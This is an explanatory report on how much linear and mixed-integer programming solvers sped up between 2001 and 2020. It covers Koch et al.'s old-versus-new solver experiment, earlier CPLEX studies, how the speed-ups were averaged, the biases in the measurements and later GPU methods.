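# Koch et al. on the speed-up of linear and mixed-integer programming solvers, 2001–2020

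## What solvers do, and how their progress was measured before 2020

Optimization solvers are programs that search for the best plan satisfying a list of constraints, and prove that no better plan exists. Airlines use them to build schedules, and power companies and logistics firms use them to plan supply. In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) measured how much faster solvers had become over two decades, and how much of the gain came from better algorithms rather than faster computers. They found that computers had become about 20 times faster at this work, and that better algorithms made solvers a further 9 times faster or so on linear programs and about 50 times faster on mixed-integer linear programs.

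### Linear programs

A linear program (LP) is a problem of minimizing or maximizing a linear function subject to linear constraints. For example, a company may want to supply several shops from several warehouses at the lowest delivery cost. The variables are the tonnes it sends from each warehouse to each shop, and they can take fractional values such as 2.7. The delivery cost is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by a fixed rate per tonne. The constraints are that every shop must get its order and no warehouse can ship more than it holds. The problem is linear because the variables are only added together or multiplied by fixed numbers.

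The constraints define a region with flat faces and sharp corners, in a space with one dimension per variable. If a problem like this one has a best solution, there is one at a corner. The simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in 1947, starts at a corner and repeatedly moves along an edge to a neighbouring corner with a lower cost, stopping when there is none. According to Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, the method's first non-trivial use was on a diet problem with 21 constraints and 77 variables, which took 120 person-days of calculation.

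Barrier methods, which grew out of a 1984 paper by Narendra Karmarkar, go through the inside of the region instead. The solver adds a penalty to the objective that rises sharply near every face, which keeps the path away from the boundary. It then shrinks the penalty step by step so that the path moves towards the best solution. Barrier methods split well across several processors and simplex hardly does, so barrier methods are increasingly the faster choice for very large LPs. Simplex has the advantage that it can restart from the old solution after a small change to the problem.

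### Branch and bound

Now suppose the company has not opened its warehouses yet. It needs room for 100 tonnes a week at the lowest cost, ignoring delivery, and has three candidate sites. Site A holds 80 tonnes and costs $800 a week, B holds 60 and costs $660, and C holds 50 and costs $600. Each site is either open or closed, so the problem has three variables that must be 0 or 1. This makes it a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Three sites give eight combinations, few enough to check by hand, but fifty sites give about a million billion.

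Solvers handle such problems by branch and bound, which for this example goes as follows.

1. Drop the whole-number requirement and solve the resulting LP, known as the LP relaxation. It opens A fully and B one-third of the way, for $1,020. No real plan can cost less than that, so $1,020 is a lower bound.
2. A third of a warehouse is useless, so split the problem in two, one branch with B open and one with B closed, and solve an LP for each. The bounds rise to $1,060 and $1,040.
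3. Keep splitting. With B open, the LP wants half of A. Opening A gives a real plan for $1,460. Closing A forces C open, which gives a real plan for $1,260.
4. Discard every branch that cannot beat the best real plan so far. With B closed, the company needs both A and C, for $1,400, so that branch goes.

The remaining plan is to open B and C for $1,260, and the search has proved that no plan is cheaper. The best plan leaves site A closed even though it has the lowest cost per tonne. At this size the method is worse than brute force, because the full search tree has eleven subproblems, or nodes, for a problem with only eight possible answers. It becomes useful when discarding one branch removes millions of combinations. Proving that a solution is optimal can also take longer than finding it. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (Mazumder and Radchenko, 2016) shows a run on a diabetes dataset in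 which the solver reached the optimal solution within a few seconds and proved it optimal only later.

Most of the progress in MILP has come from making the search tree smaller. Presolving simplifies the problem before the search begins. If the company needed 120 tonnes, B and C together would fall short, so the solver could fix A as open and have one fewer decision to make. The solver also uses heuristics to look for decent plans quickly. Rounding the one-third of B up to a whole warehouse gives a plan that opens A and B for $1,460. This plan is mediocre, but the solver can then discard any branch whose bound is above $1,460.

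Cutting planes are extra constraints that every whole-number plan satisfies and the current fractional answer violates. In the example, no single site can hold 100 tonnes, so every whole-number plan opens at least two sites, but the fractional answer opened only one and a third. Adding the constraint "at least two sites" and solving the LP again gives B and C fully open for $1,260, without branching.

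Bixby's *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (2015) describes a supply-chain model on which the 1997 version of the commercial solver CPLEX processed 489,870 nodes in 58 minutes. The 2007 version added 215 cutting planes and finished in 12 nodes and 0.63 seconds. A faster computer running the 1997 version would have taken less time, but it would still have had to process all 489,870 nodes.

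### Averaging speed-ups

One model can gain a factor of thousands while another gains nothing, so any summary depends on how one averages. Suppose a new solver is 100 times faster than the old one on one instance (a concrete problem with its data) and 100 times slower on another. The arithmetic mean of the ratios 100 and 0.01 is about 50, so the new solver looks 50 times faster. Inverting the ratios gives the same mean, which now makes the old solver look 50 times faster.

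The geometric mean multiplies the *n* ratios together and takes the *n*th root. Here it gives √(100 × 0.01) = 1, whichever way the comparison is made. It also reduces the effect of outliers. If nine instances do not change and a tenth becomes 10,000 times faster, the arithmetic mean is about 1,000 and the geometric mean about 2.5. Many studies, including Koch et al., use a shifted version, which adds a constant to every value before averaging and subtracts it afterwards, so that tiny values do not dominate.

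Geometric means can also be multiplied across successive versions. The average gain from version 1 to version 2 times the average gain from version 2 to version 3 equals the average gain from version 1 to version 3, provided that all the comparisons use the same instances and times.

### The CPLEX comparisons

Most of the evidence from before 2020 concerns CPLEX, first released in 1988. Its founder, Robert Bixby, also wrote the main accounts of its progress. *Solving Real-World Linear Programs* (Bixby 2002) covers LPs from 1987 to 2001 and attributes a speed-up of about a thousand to machines and another factor of about a thousand to algorithms. The combined factor of a million would cut a year of computing to half a minute. Koch et al. recount that between 1997 and 2001 the geometric mean speed-up over 677 instances was only 2.3, though models with more than 500,000 rows sped up by a factor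 of more than 20.

One of the largest speed-ups in Bixby's slides was on a production-planning model with 401,640 constraints. On the same 2.0 GHz Pentium 4, the 1988 version of CPLEX took 29.8 days to solve it, the 1997 version 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59.1 seconds. Bixby judged that the standard LP algorithms hardly improved after 2004.

Three later studies dealt with MILP. Bixby and four co-authors published the first in 2004, Andrea Lodi the second in 2010, and Tobias Achterberg and Roland Wunderling the third in 2013. Koch and colleagues summarize their results:

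| Study | CPLEX versions | Instances | Average speed-up | Harder instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bixby and co-authors, 2004 | 5.0 (1997) to 8.0 (2002) | 758 | about 12 | 528 times, where the old version needed over 27 hours |
| Lodi, 2010 | 1.2 (1991) to 11.0 (2007) | 1,734 | 67.9 | share solved within 30,000 seconds rose from 15.0% to 67.1% (of 1,852 instances) |
| Achterberg and Wunderling, 2013 | 8.0 (2002) to 12.5 (2012) | 2,928 | 4.71 | up to 78.6 times, where version 8.0 struggled |

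In all three studies, hard instances gained far more than the average. An instance that already takes a tenth of a second has little left to gain, while the right cutting plane may shrink a tree of a million nodes to a few dozen. Selection explains some of the pattern, since anyone who picks the instances on which the old version did worst will partly be picking those on which it was unlucky. But the averages also understate the speed-up, because runs are cut off at a time limit. In the 2013 study, the old version reached the 10,000-second limit on 732 instances and the new one on 87. A model that would have taken the old version a month was averaged in as if it had taken less than three hours.

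### Where 780,000 and 450 billion come from

Some published figures are much larger than these averages. Mazumder and Radchenko, who used MILP to select variables in statistical models, put the machine-independent speed-up of MILP solvers between 1991 and 2015 at a factor of 780,000, and the speed-up including hardware at around 450 billion. For the first figure they cite Bixby's 2012 history, which contains the basis of the calculation but not the number itself. The article could hardly have included it, since it came out three years before the period ended.

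In late 2007 Bixby recompiled twelve versions of CPLEX, from 1.2 to 11.0, for identical computers and ran each on 1,892 real-world models with a limit of 30,000 seconds. For each pair of consecutive versions, he took the models that at least one of the two had solved and computed the geometric mean of the ratios of solve times, counting 30,000 seconds for any model a version failed to solve. The speed-up was especially large in version 3.0, which was nearly 5.5 times faster than its predecessor thanks to a maturing variant of the simplex method, and in version 6.5, released in 1998, which was more than 10 times faster than its predecessor.

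The 1998 jump drew on decades of earlier research. Dantzig and two colleagues solved a 42-city travelling-salesman problem in 1954 by adding cutting planes by hand, and Ralph Gomory automated the idea four years later. Grötschel and Nešetřil (2023) recall in *The Mathematics of László Lovász* that the computer implementations of the 1960s and 1970s failed in practice. Theorists carried on anyway, but commercial solvers included almost none of their results until the developers of CPLEX put as many as they could into one release.

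Bixby multiplied all the version-to-version factors and got a total speed-up of a little over 29,000 for 1991–2007. This is equivalent to doubling about every 13 months, a rate that later appeared in OpenAI's writing on algorithmic progress. He then extended the chain with Gurobi, a newer solver whose company he had also co-founded, because its first release in 2009 performed about as well as CPLEX 11.0 on public benchmarks. Gurobi's developers measured a further speed-up of 16.2 times up to version 5.0, which brings the total to about 470,000 by 2012.

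Bertsimas, King and Mazumder (2015), in *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens*, multiplied 29,000 by 20 to get a speed-up of 580,000 for 1991–2013. The figure of 780,000 implies a Gurobi factor of about 27, close to the 27.6 that Bixby's 2015 slides give for Gurobi 6.0, so it was probably calculated the same way, with a newer Gurobi release. The slides include one more release and give a total of over 1.1 million. Grötschel and Nešetřil reproduce a later chart of Bixby's that reaches 3.5 million by 2019.

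Lodi compared CPLEX 1.2 and 11.0 directly, with the same time limit, and got a speed-up of 67.9, whereas multiplying the factors between successive versions gives 29,000. The direct figure is surely too low. If the old version needed a year for a model that the new one solves in 30 seconds, the true gain is about a million, but the direct comparison stops the old version at 30,000 seconds and records a gain of 1,000. The multiplied figure leaves out, for each pair of versions, the models that neither could solve, so the early factors come from models that the solvers of the early 1990s could already solve, or nearly. Multiplying the factors assumes that every other model would have gained as much at each step. Bixby called the result "projected", but people tend to omit the word when they repeat the number.

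The measured speed-up between two versions can also change when someone measures it again. The speed-up from Gurobi 1.0 to 5.0 was a factor of 16.2 in the 2012 article and 12.8 in the 2015 slides. It fell to 9.3 in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2017), a later edition of the same talk, presumably because the set of test models had changed.

The 450 billion figure has much weaker support. Mazumder and Radchenko multiplied the algorithmic speed-up of 780,000 by 570,000, a hardware gain for 1993 to 2015 that they estimated from the Top500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers. Bertsimas and colleagues had reached "200 billion" the same way, with a hardware factor of 320,000 taken from peak supercomputer speed. Much of the growth in that speed comes from using more processors, which does little for a solver built around the simplex method. Bixby's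 2015 slides imply a far smaller hardware gain. He estimated that a current solver on a 1991 machine would be about 400 times faster than a 1991 solver on a current machine. If algorithms had become 1.1 million times faster, machines had become a little under 3,000 times faster, and multiplying that by 780,000 gives a combined speed-up of around 2 billion. Inflated estimates continued anyway. In his talk *Benchmarking Optimization Software*, Mittelmann, who maintains the field's best-known public benchmarks, put the historic MILP speed-up at one trillion.

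### The gap by 2020

Koch and colleagues counted five studies that followed CPLEX alone, and judged all the earlier comparisons to be at least ten years old. Other work measured a wider range of solvers from 1996 to 2011, using MIPLIB 2010, an edition of the public library of MILP test instances. It found the same split, with no speed-up on instances that were already quick to solve and a large one on difficult instances. Nobody had measured progress across competing solvers through the 2010s.

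One reason is that old solvers are hard to run. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch (2016), in *Progress in Academic Computational Integer Programming*, looked into reproducing results that Martin had obtained in the late 1990s with his own solver, SIP. They had the source code and a computer like the original, but the computer had no compiler. SIP also depended on CPLEX 5.0, for which every licence had expired. IBM, which by then owned CPLEX, would not release the old code because of the legal effort involved. A new comparison would need working copies of twenty-year-old programs from more than one company.

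## The experiment: old and new solvers on the same computer

IBM, which had not released the code of CPLEX 5.0 for the earlier study, supplied Koch and colleagues with version 7.0 of its solver. FICO and MOSEK supplied old versions of their solvers, Xpress and MOSEK. Koch and colleagues also found a Pentium III computer that still worked.

Koch et al. ran the old solvers on both the Pentium III and a modern desktop computer with an Intel i7-9700 processor. They ran the new solvers only on the i7, because no current versions exist for 32-bit machines like the Pentium III. They therefore measured hardware progress by comparing the old solvers on the two computers, and algorithmic progress by comparing the old and new solvers on the i7.

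### The virtual best solver

For each instance, the study compares the fastest time of any old solver with the fastest time of any new solver, which may not be the old solver's successor. This compares two virtual best solvers, imaginary programs that always pick the fastest real solver for each instance.

| | Old group | New group |
|---|---|---|
| LPs and MILPs | CPLEX 7.0 (2000), Xpress 14.10 (2002) | CPLEX 12.10 (2019), Gurobi 9.0 (2020), Xpress 8.11 (2020) |
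| LPs only | MOSEK 3.2 (2003) | MOSEK 8.1 (2017), COPT 1.4 (2020) |

(Xpress 8.11 is the newer release, despite its lower number.)

This choice was based on experience with MIPLIB 2010. The three main commercial solvers had roughly the same average time on that benchmark, but on a single instance the fastest could be 1,000 times faster than the slowest, and no solver was fastest on every instance. When the benchmark came out, every instance was solvable within an hour by at least one of the three, but it took years until any single solver could solve them all that quickly. Someone with a hard problem can try several solvers, so the best result among them is a reasonable measure of what the field could do at the time.

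Koch and colleagues note that a given LP algorithm in a given solver often did not get faster, but the fastest choice in 2020 was faster than the fastest choice in 2001. The comparison therefore does not measure what a customer gained by upgrading.

The method probably favours the new group a little, because that group had more attempts at each MILP. The old group had two attempts, one per solver. The new group had six, since each of its three solvers ran once with a single thread and once with up to eight (a thread is a sequence of instructions that one processor core can run on its own). Solve times depend partly on luck, and even reordering a model's constraints can change them a lot, so the best of six attempts would tend to beat the best of two even if the solvers were equally good.

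A virtual best solver tends to gain more when the real solvers are more evenly matched. *Visualizations of Mittelmann benchmarks*, a web page that recomputes the results of Mittelmann's public tests, has figures from late 2025 and early 2026. On one LP benchmark with ten closely or loosely matched solvers, the virtual best was more than three times faster than the best real solver. On the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark, where one solver was far ahead of the other five, the virtual best was only about 18% faster.

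All solvers in the study ran with their default settings. If defaults have improved over time, an expert adjusting the settings by hand would have helped the old programs more, although the new programs also have more settings to adjust. In their slides on the study, Koch and colleagues consider the objection that a solver may do much better with a particular setting. They reply that a fair comparison using adjusted settings is possible only if the vendors submit the settings themselves.

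### How much faster computers became

The first hardware test ran the barrier code of CPLEX 7 on 33 LPs, using a single thread. It left out crossover, the final step that moves from a solution inside the feasible region to one at a corner. The i7 was on average 21 times faster than the Pentium III, with speed-ups on individual LPs ranging from 16 to nearly 47.

Barrier and simplex methods make different demands on a computer, so Koch and colleagues ran a second test with 16 network-flow problems. These are LPs about sending goods through a network at the lowest cost, and CPLEX has a special version of the simplex method for them. This code seems not to have changed between versions 7.0 and 12.10, because both versions took exactly the same number of steps on every instance. The slides give the average times:

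| Software | Computer | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| CPLEX 7.0 | Pentium III | 1,146 seconds |
| CPLEX 7.0 | i7, otherwise idle | 56 seconds |
| CPLEX 12.10 | i7, otherwise idle | 56 seconds |
| CPLEX 12.10 | i7, fully loaded | 121 seconds |

The idle i7 was about 20 times faster than the Pentium III. The two versions of CPLEX took the same time on it, which suggests that twenty years of better compilers made little difference to this particular code. (A compiler translates the source code of a program into instructions for the processor.)

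Only part of the gain comes from clock speed. The Pentium III ran at 870 MHz and the i7 at up to 4.7 GHz, a ratio of 5.4. The remaining factor of nearly 4 must come from other improvements, such as faster memory and processors that do more per clock cycle.

On the loaded i7 the speed-up was about half as large, with individual values from about 7 to 17. The load was a benchmark program that keeps the memory system busy, and the network code depends heavily on memory. The factor of 20 therefore applies to one program running alone on one core, and somebody running a solver on a busy server would have seen a smaller speed-up.

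The factor also depends on the choice of old computer. Pentium III processors at about 1 GHz and Pentium 4 processors at 1.5 GHz were already on sale in 2001, so a comparison with the newest machines of that year would probably have given a slightly lower factor.

The gain was also uneven over the two decades. Koch, Ralphs and Shinano (2012), in *Could We Use a Million Cores to Solve an Integer Program?*, date the slowdown to about 2006. Until then, cores became much faster with every generation. Afterwards, clock speeds hardly rose, and manufacturers added more cores instead.

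### How much faster solvers became

For the main test, both groups ran on the i7. Most of the LPs came from Mittelmann's benchmarks and the LP relaxations of MIPLIB 2017 instances. Koch and colleagues added three large models from their own research on energy systems so that the set would include some hard instances no developer had seen in a benchmark. The MILPs came from the 2003, 2010 and 2017 editions of MIPLIB.

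Koch et al. left out instances that were too easy to time properly. They excluded an LP if the old group solved it in under 10 seconds or the new group in under 1 second, and a MILP only if both were true. They also removed MILPs that the new group could not solve within six hours, since the old group had little chance with those, and three that caused numerical trouble. They note that a stricter definition of "too easy" produces a larger speed-up.

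The averages cover only the instances that both groups solved within 24 hours (56 of 60 LPs and 105 of 339 MILPs), so they leave out those that only the new solvers could solve. On average, the new group was about 9 times faster for LPs and about 50 times faster for MILPs. The old group was never faster, though the two groups tied on one instance at about two seconds. Of the instances that the old group solved within 24 hours, the one that took it longest took the new group less than three minutes.

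Both factors are shifted geometric means. For *N* times *c*₁ to *c*_N and a shift *s*, Mittelmann gives the formula as

[(*c*₁ + *s*) × (*c*₂ + *s*) × … × (*c*_N + *s*)]^(1/*N*) − *s*.

Suppose a new solver cuts the time for one instance from 0.1 to 0.01 seconds and still needs 100 seconds for another. By the plain geometric mean it is 3.2 times faster, although nobody would notice the difference. With the shift of 1 second that Koch and colleagues used, it is only 5% faster. Mittelmann usually uses a shift of 10 seconds.

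Koch et al. also counted every time below one second as one second, because they could not measure more finely. The new solvers needed less than a second for several MILPs that had taken the old solvers up to 6,000 seconds, so the true speed-up on those instances is larger than the recorded one.

The averages hide an enormous spread, especially for MILPs. Koch and colleagues list nine MILPs for which they ran the old solvers on the Pentium III and the new ones on the i7. The speed-ups in that list therefore combine hardware and algorithms. Dividing by 20 gives a rough idea of the algorithmic part, as in the last column here, which shows seven of the nine:

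| Instance | Nodes, old | Nodes, new | Time, old (s) | Time, new (s) | Combined speed-up | Divided by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nw04 | 131 | 24 | 54 | 1.62 | 33 | 1.7 |
| mas76 | 467,454 | 192,719 | 198 | 3.50 | 57 | 2.9 |
| air05 | 1,961 | 2,189 | 440 | 2.11 | 209 | 10 |
| qiu | 36,452 | 4,434 | 1,393 | 1.49 | 935 | 47 |
| cap6000 | 16,768 | 1 | 268 | 0.10 | 2,680 | 130 |
| bell5 | 687,056 | 915 | 411 | 0.03 | 13,700 | 690 |
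| neos1171737 | 28,354 | 1 | 116,745 | 2.67 | 43,725 | 2,200 |

The largest gains come from smaller search trees. The old solver took more than 32 hours on the last instance, while the new one takes under three seconds because it finishes at the first node, without branching. Across all 339 MILPs, the old group solved 2 instances without branching and the new group solved 25. But the new solver was also about 200 times faster on air05, where the tree grew slightly, so it must also process each node much faster or process several at once.

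The results for mas76 show how much the choice of solver matters. The best new run took 3.5 seconds, but the slowest new solver needed 45 seconds on a single thread. The best old solver took 198 seconds on the Pentium III, and would take about 10 on the i7 if the usual hardware factor applies. At least one modern solver was therefore probably slower on this instance than the best one from two decades earlier.

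### Totals and annual rates

Multiplying the hardware and algorithm factors gives a total speed-up of 20 × 9 = 180 for LPs and 20 × 50 = 1,000 for MILPs. A MILP that took 15 minutes in 2001 would take about a second in 2020.

Koch and colleagues calculated these totals rather than measuring them, because running the whole test set on the Pentium III would have taken far too long. They assumed that the factor of 20 they had measured on LPs also holds for MILPs. As a rough check, the nine instances with direct measurements have a geometric mean speed-up of about 565, which is the same order of magnitude as 1,000, though nine hand-picked instances are weak evidence.

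If a factor *f* builds up at a constant rate over 20 years, the annual growth is *f*^(1/20) − 1 and the doubling time is 20 × ln 2 / ln *f*. For MILP algorithms, the twentieth root of 50 is 1.216, which gives the 22% a year that the study reports. The same formulas give the other rates:

| | Factor over 20 years | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP algorithms | 9 | 12% | 6.3 years |
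| Hardware | 20 | 16% | 4.6 years |
| MILP algorithms | 50 | 22% | 3.5 years |
| LPs, total | 180 | 30% | 2.7 years |
| MILPs, total | 1,000 | 41% | 2.0 years |

By this measure, algorithms improved faster than hardware for MILPs and more slowly for LPs.

The study compares only two points in time, so the rates don't show whether progress was steady or came in a few big jumps. The rates are also approximate because they are calculated over 20 years, while the old MILP solvers date from 2000 and 2002 and the new ones from 2019 and 2020. Counting 18 years instead would raise the growth rate of MILP algorithms to 24% and cut the doubling time to 3.2 years.

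### What changed in the algorithms

Koch and colleagues found little theoretical progress for LPs. Developers did improve the preprocessing and the parallel barrier methods, and they wrote faster linear algebra routines that skip more of the zeros in the data. (In a large model, most variables appear in only a few constraints, so nearly all the coefficients are zero.) A parallel simplex method now exists, but it gains little from additional cores.

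The list for MILPs is longer:

- **New heuristics.** One of them, called RINS, compares the best plan so far with the solution of the LP relaxation. It fixes the variables on which the two agree and searches the much smaller problem that remains. Another, local branching, looks only at plans that differ from the best one in a few decisions.
- **New cutting planes.** Some of these exploit special structures, such as networks that carry several kinds of goods.
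- **Conflict analysis.** When a branch turns out to have no valid plan, the solver works out which decisions clashed and avoids that combination in the rest of the tree.
- **Symmetry detection.** If two warehouse sites are identical, the solver does not need to examine both "open the first" and "open the second".

Nobody can say how much each item contributed to the factor of 50. The solvers are commercial products, and their makers do not publish everything they add. The virtual best solver adds a further difficulty, since the old time for an instance may come from CPLEX and the new one from Gurobi. Even with full access to the code, the contributions would not simply add up. One preprocessing step may remove variables and thereby allow another to remove more, so the two together achieve more than the sum of their separate effects. In other cases two steps overlap, and switching one off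 makes little difference because the other has some of the same effect.

### Hardware gains that count as algorithmic

The distinction between hardware and algorithmic improvements is also unclear. Some hardware improvements, such as higher clock speeds and faster memory, speed up old programs automatically. Others help only programs that are recompiled or rewritten. Old code cannot use the newer instructions that process several numbers at once, and it gains almost nothing from additional cores unless it was designed for them. A 32-bit program cannot use more than 4 GB of memory.

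The hardware tests ran old code on a single thread, so they measure only the gains that old code gets automatically from newer hardware. In the main test, the new solvers could use up to eight threads, 64-bit memory and modern compilers. The old solvers ran on one thread, except for the barrier methods in Xpress and MOSEK. This design implies that some of what the study counts as algorithmic progress comes from newer hardware that only newer software can use. This is an inference, and the study gives no estimate of the size of the effect.

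Threads are probably the biggest factor for MILPs. Koch, Ralphs and Shinano report that going from 1 to 12 threads made the solvers of about 2010 only around 3 times faster on average. They also ran Gurobi on five instances with large search trees, where 32 threads typically gave a speed-up of about 3, or about 10 in the best case. The gains are limited partly because threads compete for access to memory, and partly because they explore branches that a single thread would already have discarded. On two of the instances, the solver sometimes processed up to 30 times as many nodes as with one thread.

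If eight threads made the new solvers 2 to 3 times faster on the shared MILPs, other improvements would account for only a factor of 17 to 25, with a doubling time of 4.3 to 4.9 years instead of 3.5. That is about the same pace as the hardware. The real effect of the threads may well be smaller, since many of these instances now need so few nodes that extra threads help little. One can also argue that parallel code counts as algorithmic progress, because developers had to redesign their programs to use the cores. The total speed-up is 1,000 whether parallel code is counted as algorithmic or hardware progress.

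An experiment in a neighbouring field managed to fill in the fourth combination, new software on an old computer. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, studied programs that decide whether a logical formula can be made true. They took three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, and ran all six on a Pentium III from 1999 and on a computer from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 instances. The average numbers of solved instances were:

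| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

New hardware let the old solvers solve 27 more instances and the new solvers 97 more. Better algorithms added 41 solved instances on the old computer and 111 on the new one. Multithreading cannot explain why the new solvers gained more from the new hardware, because all six solvers ran on a single thread. Fichte and colleagues suspect that developers had tuned some of the new solvers to modern processors. The winner of a 2019 solver competition did especially badly on the old computer, solving 77 instances there and 195 on the new one.

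The SAT experiment counted solved instances rather than measuring speed-ups, and the new solvers could hardly have solved many more than 191 of the 200. Still, the progress attributed to algorithms clearly depends on the computer. Koch and colleagues measured hardware progress with old code and algorithmic progress on the new machine. In the SAT experiment, that pairing makes hardware look least important and algorithms most important. If MILP solvers behave the same way, the new ones would have beaten the old ones by less than a factor of 50 on a computer from 2001.

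## What the averages leave out, and what has happened since 2020

The factor of 50 covers only the MILPs that both groups could solve. On 149 of the 240 instances in the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark, every old solver failed, even with 24 hours on the modern i7. The new group solved those 149 in a geometric mean of 104 seconds, which Koch and colleagues call their most impressive result. The best new run took less than ten minutes on 123 of them and more than an hour on only two. All three new solvers finished 105 of the 149 within six hours, so the success does not depend on a single program.

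Elsewhere the paper gives the count as 156 of 240 and calls that 62%, and Koch and colleagues repeat the figure in their slides. But 156 of 240 is 65%. A count of 149 gives 62%, so 156 is probably a mistake.

LPs have no comparable group. Given enough time and memory, the old solvers finished every LP in the test set that the new ones could solve.

### Scoring runs that never finish

A speed-up is a ratio of two solve times, and for these 149 instances the old solver's time is unknown because Koch and colleagues stopped it after 24 hours. Dividing 24 hours by 104 seconds gives 830, but they reject this number as misleading, since the old solver might have needed two days or a thousand years to finish.

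Benchmarks often count the time limit as the solve time in such cases. Some also multiply it by a penalty, because failing is worse than being slow. With a tenfold penalty and a limit of 24 hours, a failed run counts as ten days. Koch et al. tried several combinations on the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark and got these "speed-ups":

| Time limit | No penalty | Tenfold penalty | Hundredfold penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
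| 1 hour | 37 | 226 | 1,374 |
| 24 hours | 335 | 1,647 | 8,125 |

The same solvers on the same instances can thus look 37 or 8,125 times faster. The penalized scores are not really speed-ups, because nobody observed runs of ten or a hundred days.

The figure of 335 is easier to defend and, like the averages in the CPLEX studies, probably understates the gain on this benchmark. But it depends on how many instances the benchmark happens to contain that the old solvers could not solve. Adding more of them or raising the time limit increases the figure. Koch et al. therefore separately reported a speed-up for the instances that both groups solved and a count for the rest.

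The count also depends on the choice of instances. According to the slides, an instance qualified for the benchmark only if at least one of the solvers tested for the library could solve it within four hours and at least half of them needed ten seconds or more. These rules guaranteed that recent solvers could handle nearly everything in the set, but guaranteed nothing of the kind for the solvers of 2001. The 62% is therefore a share of problems that were challenging but solvable around 2017. The share could be quite different among all the problems that companies want to solve.

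### Which way the biases point

Developers test their solvers on MIPLIB and adjust them until they do well there, which favours the new solvers. Koch and colleagues concede that this may exaggerate the progress.

An experiment with CPLEX, run by a competing vendor, suggests that the effect can be large. *MindOpt Adapter for CPLEX Benchmarking Performance Analysis* (2023) describes how the developers of MindOpt, Alibaba's solver, adapted the settings of a 2019 version of CPLEX to their own collection of problems, which included the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark. CPLEX had a reputation for weak results on that benchmark, but the adapted version solved 232 of the 240 instances, more than any other solver in their comparison.

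The choice of hard instances also favours the new solvers, because people rarely submit a problem to a library if a solver handles it at the first attempt. Timo Berthold, one of the study's authors, also worked for FICO, the maker of Xpress, although a comparison of virtual best solvers gives no single vendor an obvious advantage.

Leaving out the unsolved instances, by contrast, lowers the average speed-up because it removes the cases with the largest gains. Koch et al. conclude that their averages considerably underestimate algorithmic progress. That seems right for the ability to solve MILPs in general, but most of the known biases overstate progress on the instances behind the factor of 50.

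### Are the new solvers more predictable?

Reordering a model's constraints affects solve times because it can change which of two equally good options a solver tries first. Koch and colleagues tested whether solvers had become less sensitive to this. They took the instances that both groups could solve, shuffled the constraints and variables of each in ten random ways, and ran every solver on every version with a limit of two hours. For each version they took the smallest number of nodes that any solver in the group needed. They then calculated a score for how much this number varied across the ten versions:

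| | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 0.138 | 0.093 |
| New solvers, one thread | 0.070 | 0.058 |
| New solvers, eight threads | 0.114 | 0.069 |

The new solvers varied about half as much as the old ones with one thread, but the improvement in the mean was much smaller with eight threads.

Some of the fall probably comes from the scoring method. Koch et al. added 100 to every node count so that a change from one node to two would not look dramatic, but this also hides larger swings in small trees. A range of 5 to 50 nodes for a new solver becomes 105 to 150, while a range of 500 to 5,000 for an old solver becomes 600 to 5,100, although both vary by a factor of ten. The best of three solvers also tends to vary less than the best of two.

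### Why faster computers help so little

Koch and colleagues argue that faster computers alone hardly extend the range of MILPs that people can solve. Their evidence is that giving the old solvers 24 hours instead of two, which is much like giving them a computer twelve times faster, let them solve at most 14 more of the study's 339 MILPs.

Branch and bound makes this plausible. Each additional yes-or-no decision can double the number of combinations, so a brute-force search on a computer 20 times faster can handle only about four more warehouse sites.

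However, the evidence for this claim covers only what happens after the first two hours. Someone who needs an answer within a minute may benefit much more from a faster machine. In the SAT experiment, which had a 15-minute limit, the newer computer let the old solvers finish one and a half times as many instances.

*An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that ParaSCIP, a solver for supercomputers, used up to 80,000 cores to solve 14 previously unsolved MIPLIB instances. Koch and colleagues think that adding processors makes this difference for few instances. They also expected diminishing returns from algorithms, because each new idea helps a smaller subset of instances than the last. But they noted that every release still brought significant improvements, while the gains from hardware had "gone mostly stale".

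On four of the 13 instances that took the new group more than half an hour, a single-threaded run was the fastest. These four need little branching, and the solver spends most of its time on the first LP. A faster method for solving large LPs would help with such instances, and one appeared soon afterwards.

### Linear programming on graphics processors

As of 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading LP or MILP solver that used graphics processing units (GPUs). GPUs have thousands of small cores and work best when every core does the same simple operation on different data. Simplex and barrier methods repeatedly solve large systems of equations in which most coefficients are zero, and that work is hard to split evenly among the cores.

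The new approach avoids those systems. It began with an algorithm called PDLP, which is now part of Google's OR-Tools software. Suppose the LP is to minimize *cᵀx* subject to *Ax* ≥ *b* and *x* ≥ 0. PDLP keeps a plan *x* and a list of prices *y*, one for each constraint, and updates both in every round:

*x*_new = max(0, *x* − *τ*(*c* − *Aᵀy*))

*y*_new = max(0, *y* + *σ*(*b* − *A*(2*x*_new − *x*)))

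The numbers *τ* and *σ* set the step sizes. In the delivery problem, the first line increases deliveries that cost less than the current prices justify and cuts those that cost more. The second line raises the price for shops that receive too little and lowers it for shops that receive too much. The term 2*x*_new − *x* projects the latest change in the plan one step further, which keeps the plan and the prices from oscillating. From time to time the algorithm restarts from a better point.

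The main work in each round is multiplying a matrix by a vector, which breaks up into many small sums that a GPU can calculate at once. But the method may need a great many rounds to reach a precise answer.

It does best on very large problems, such as zib03, an LP with 29 million variables and 20 million constraints that became public in 2008. Koch and colleagues report that CPLEX first solved it in 2009, after 139 days, and that by about 2020 newer software needed 16.5 hours on a machine with 88 cores. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *cuPDLP-C*, solved it in 916 seconds on a single NVIDIA H100 GPU. That is 65 times faster, but the comparison somewhat favors the GPU because the solver stopped at a relative error of one in a million and did not look for an exact corner solution, and the timing excludes preprocessing.

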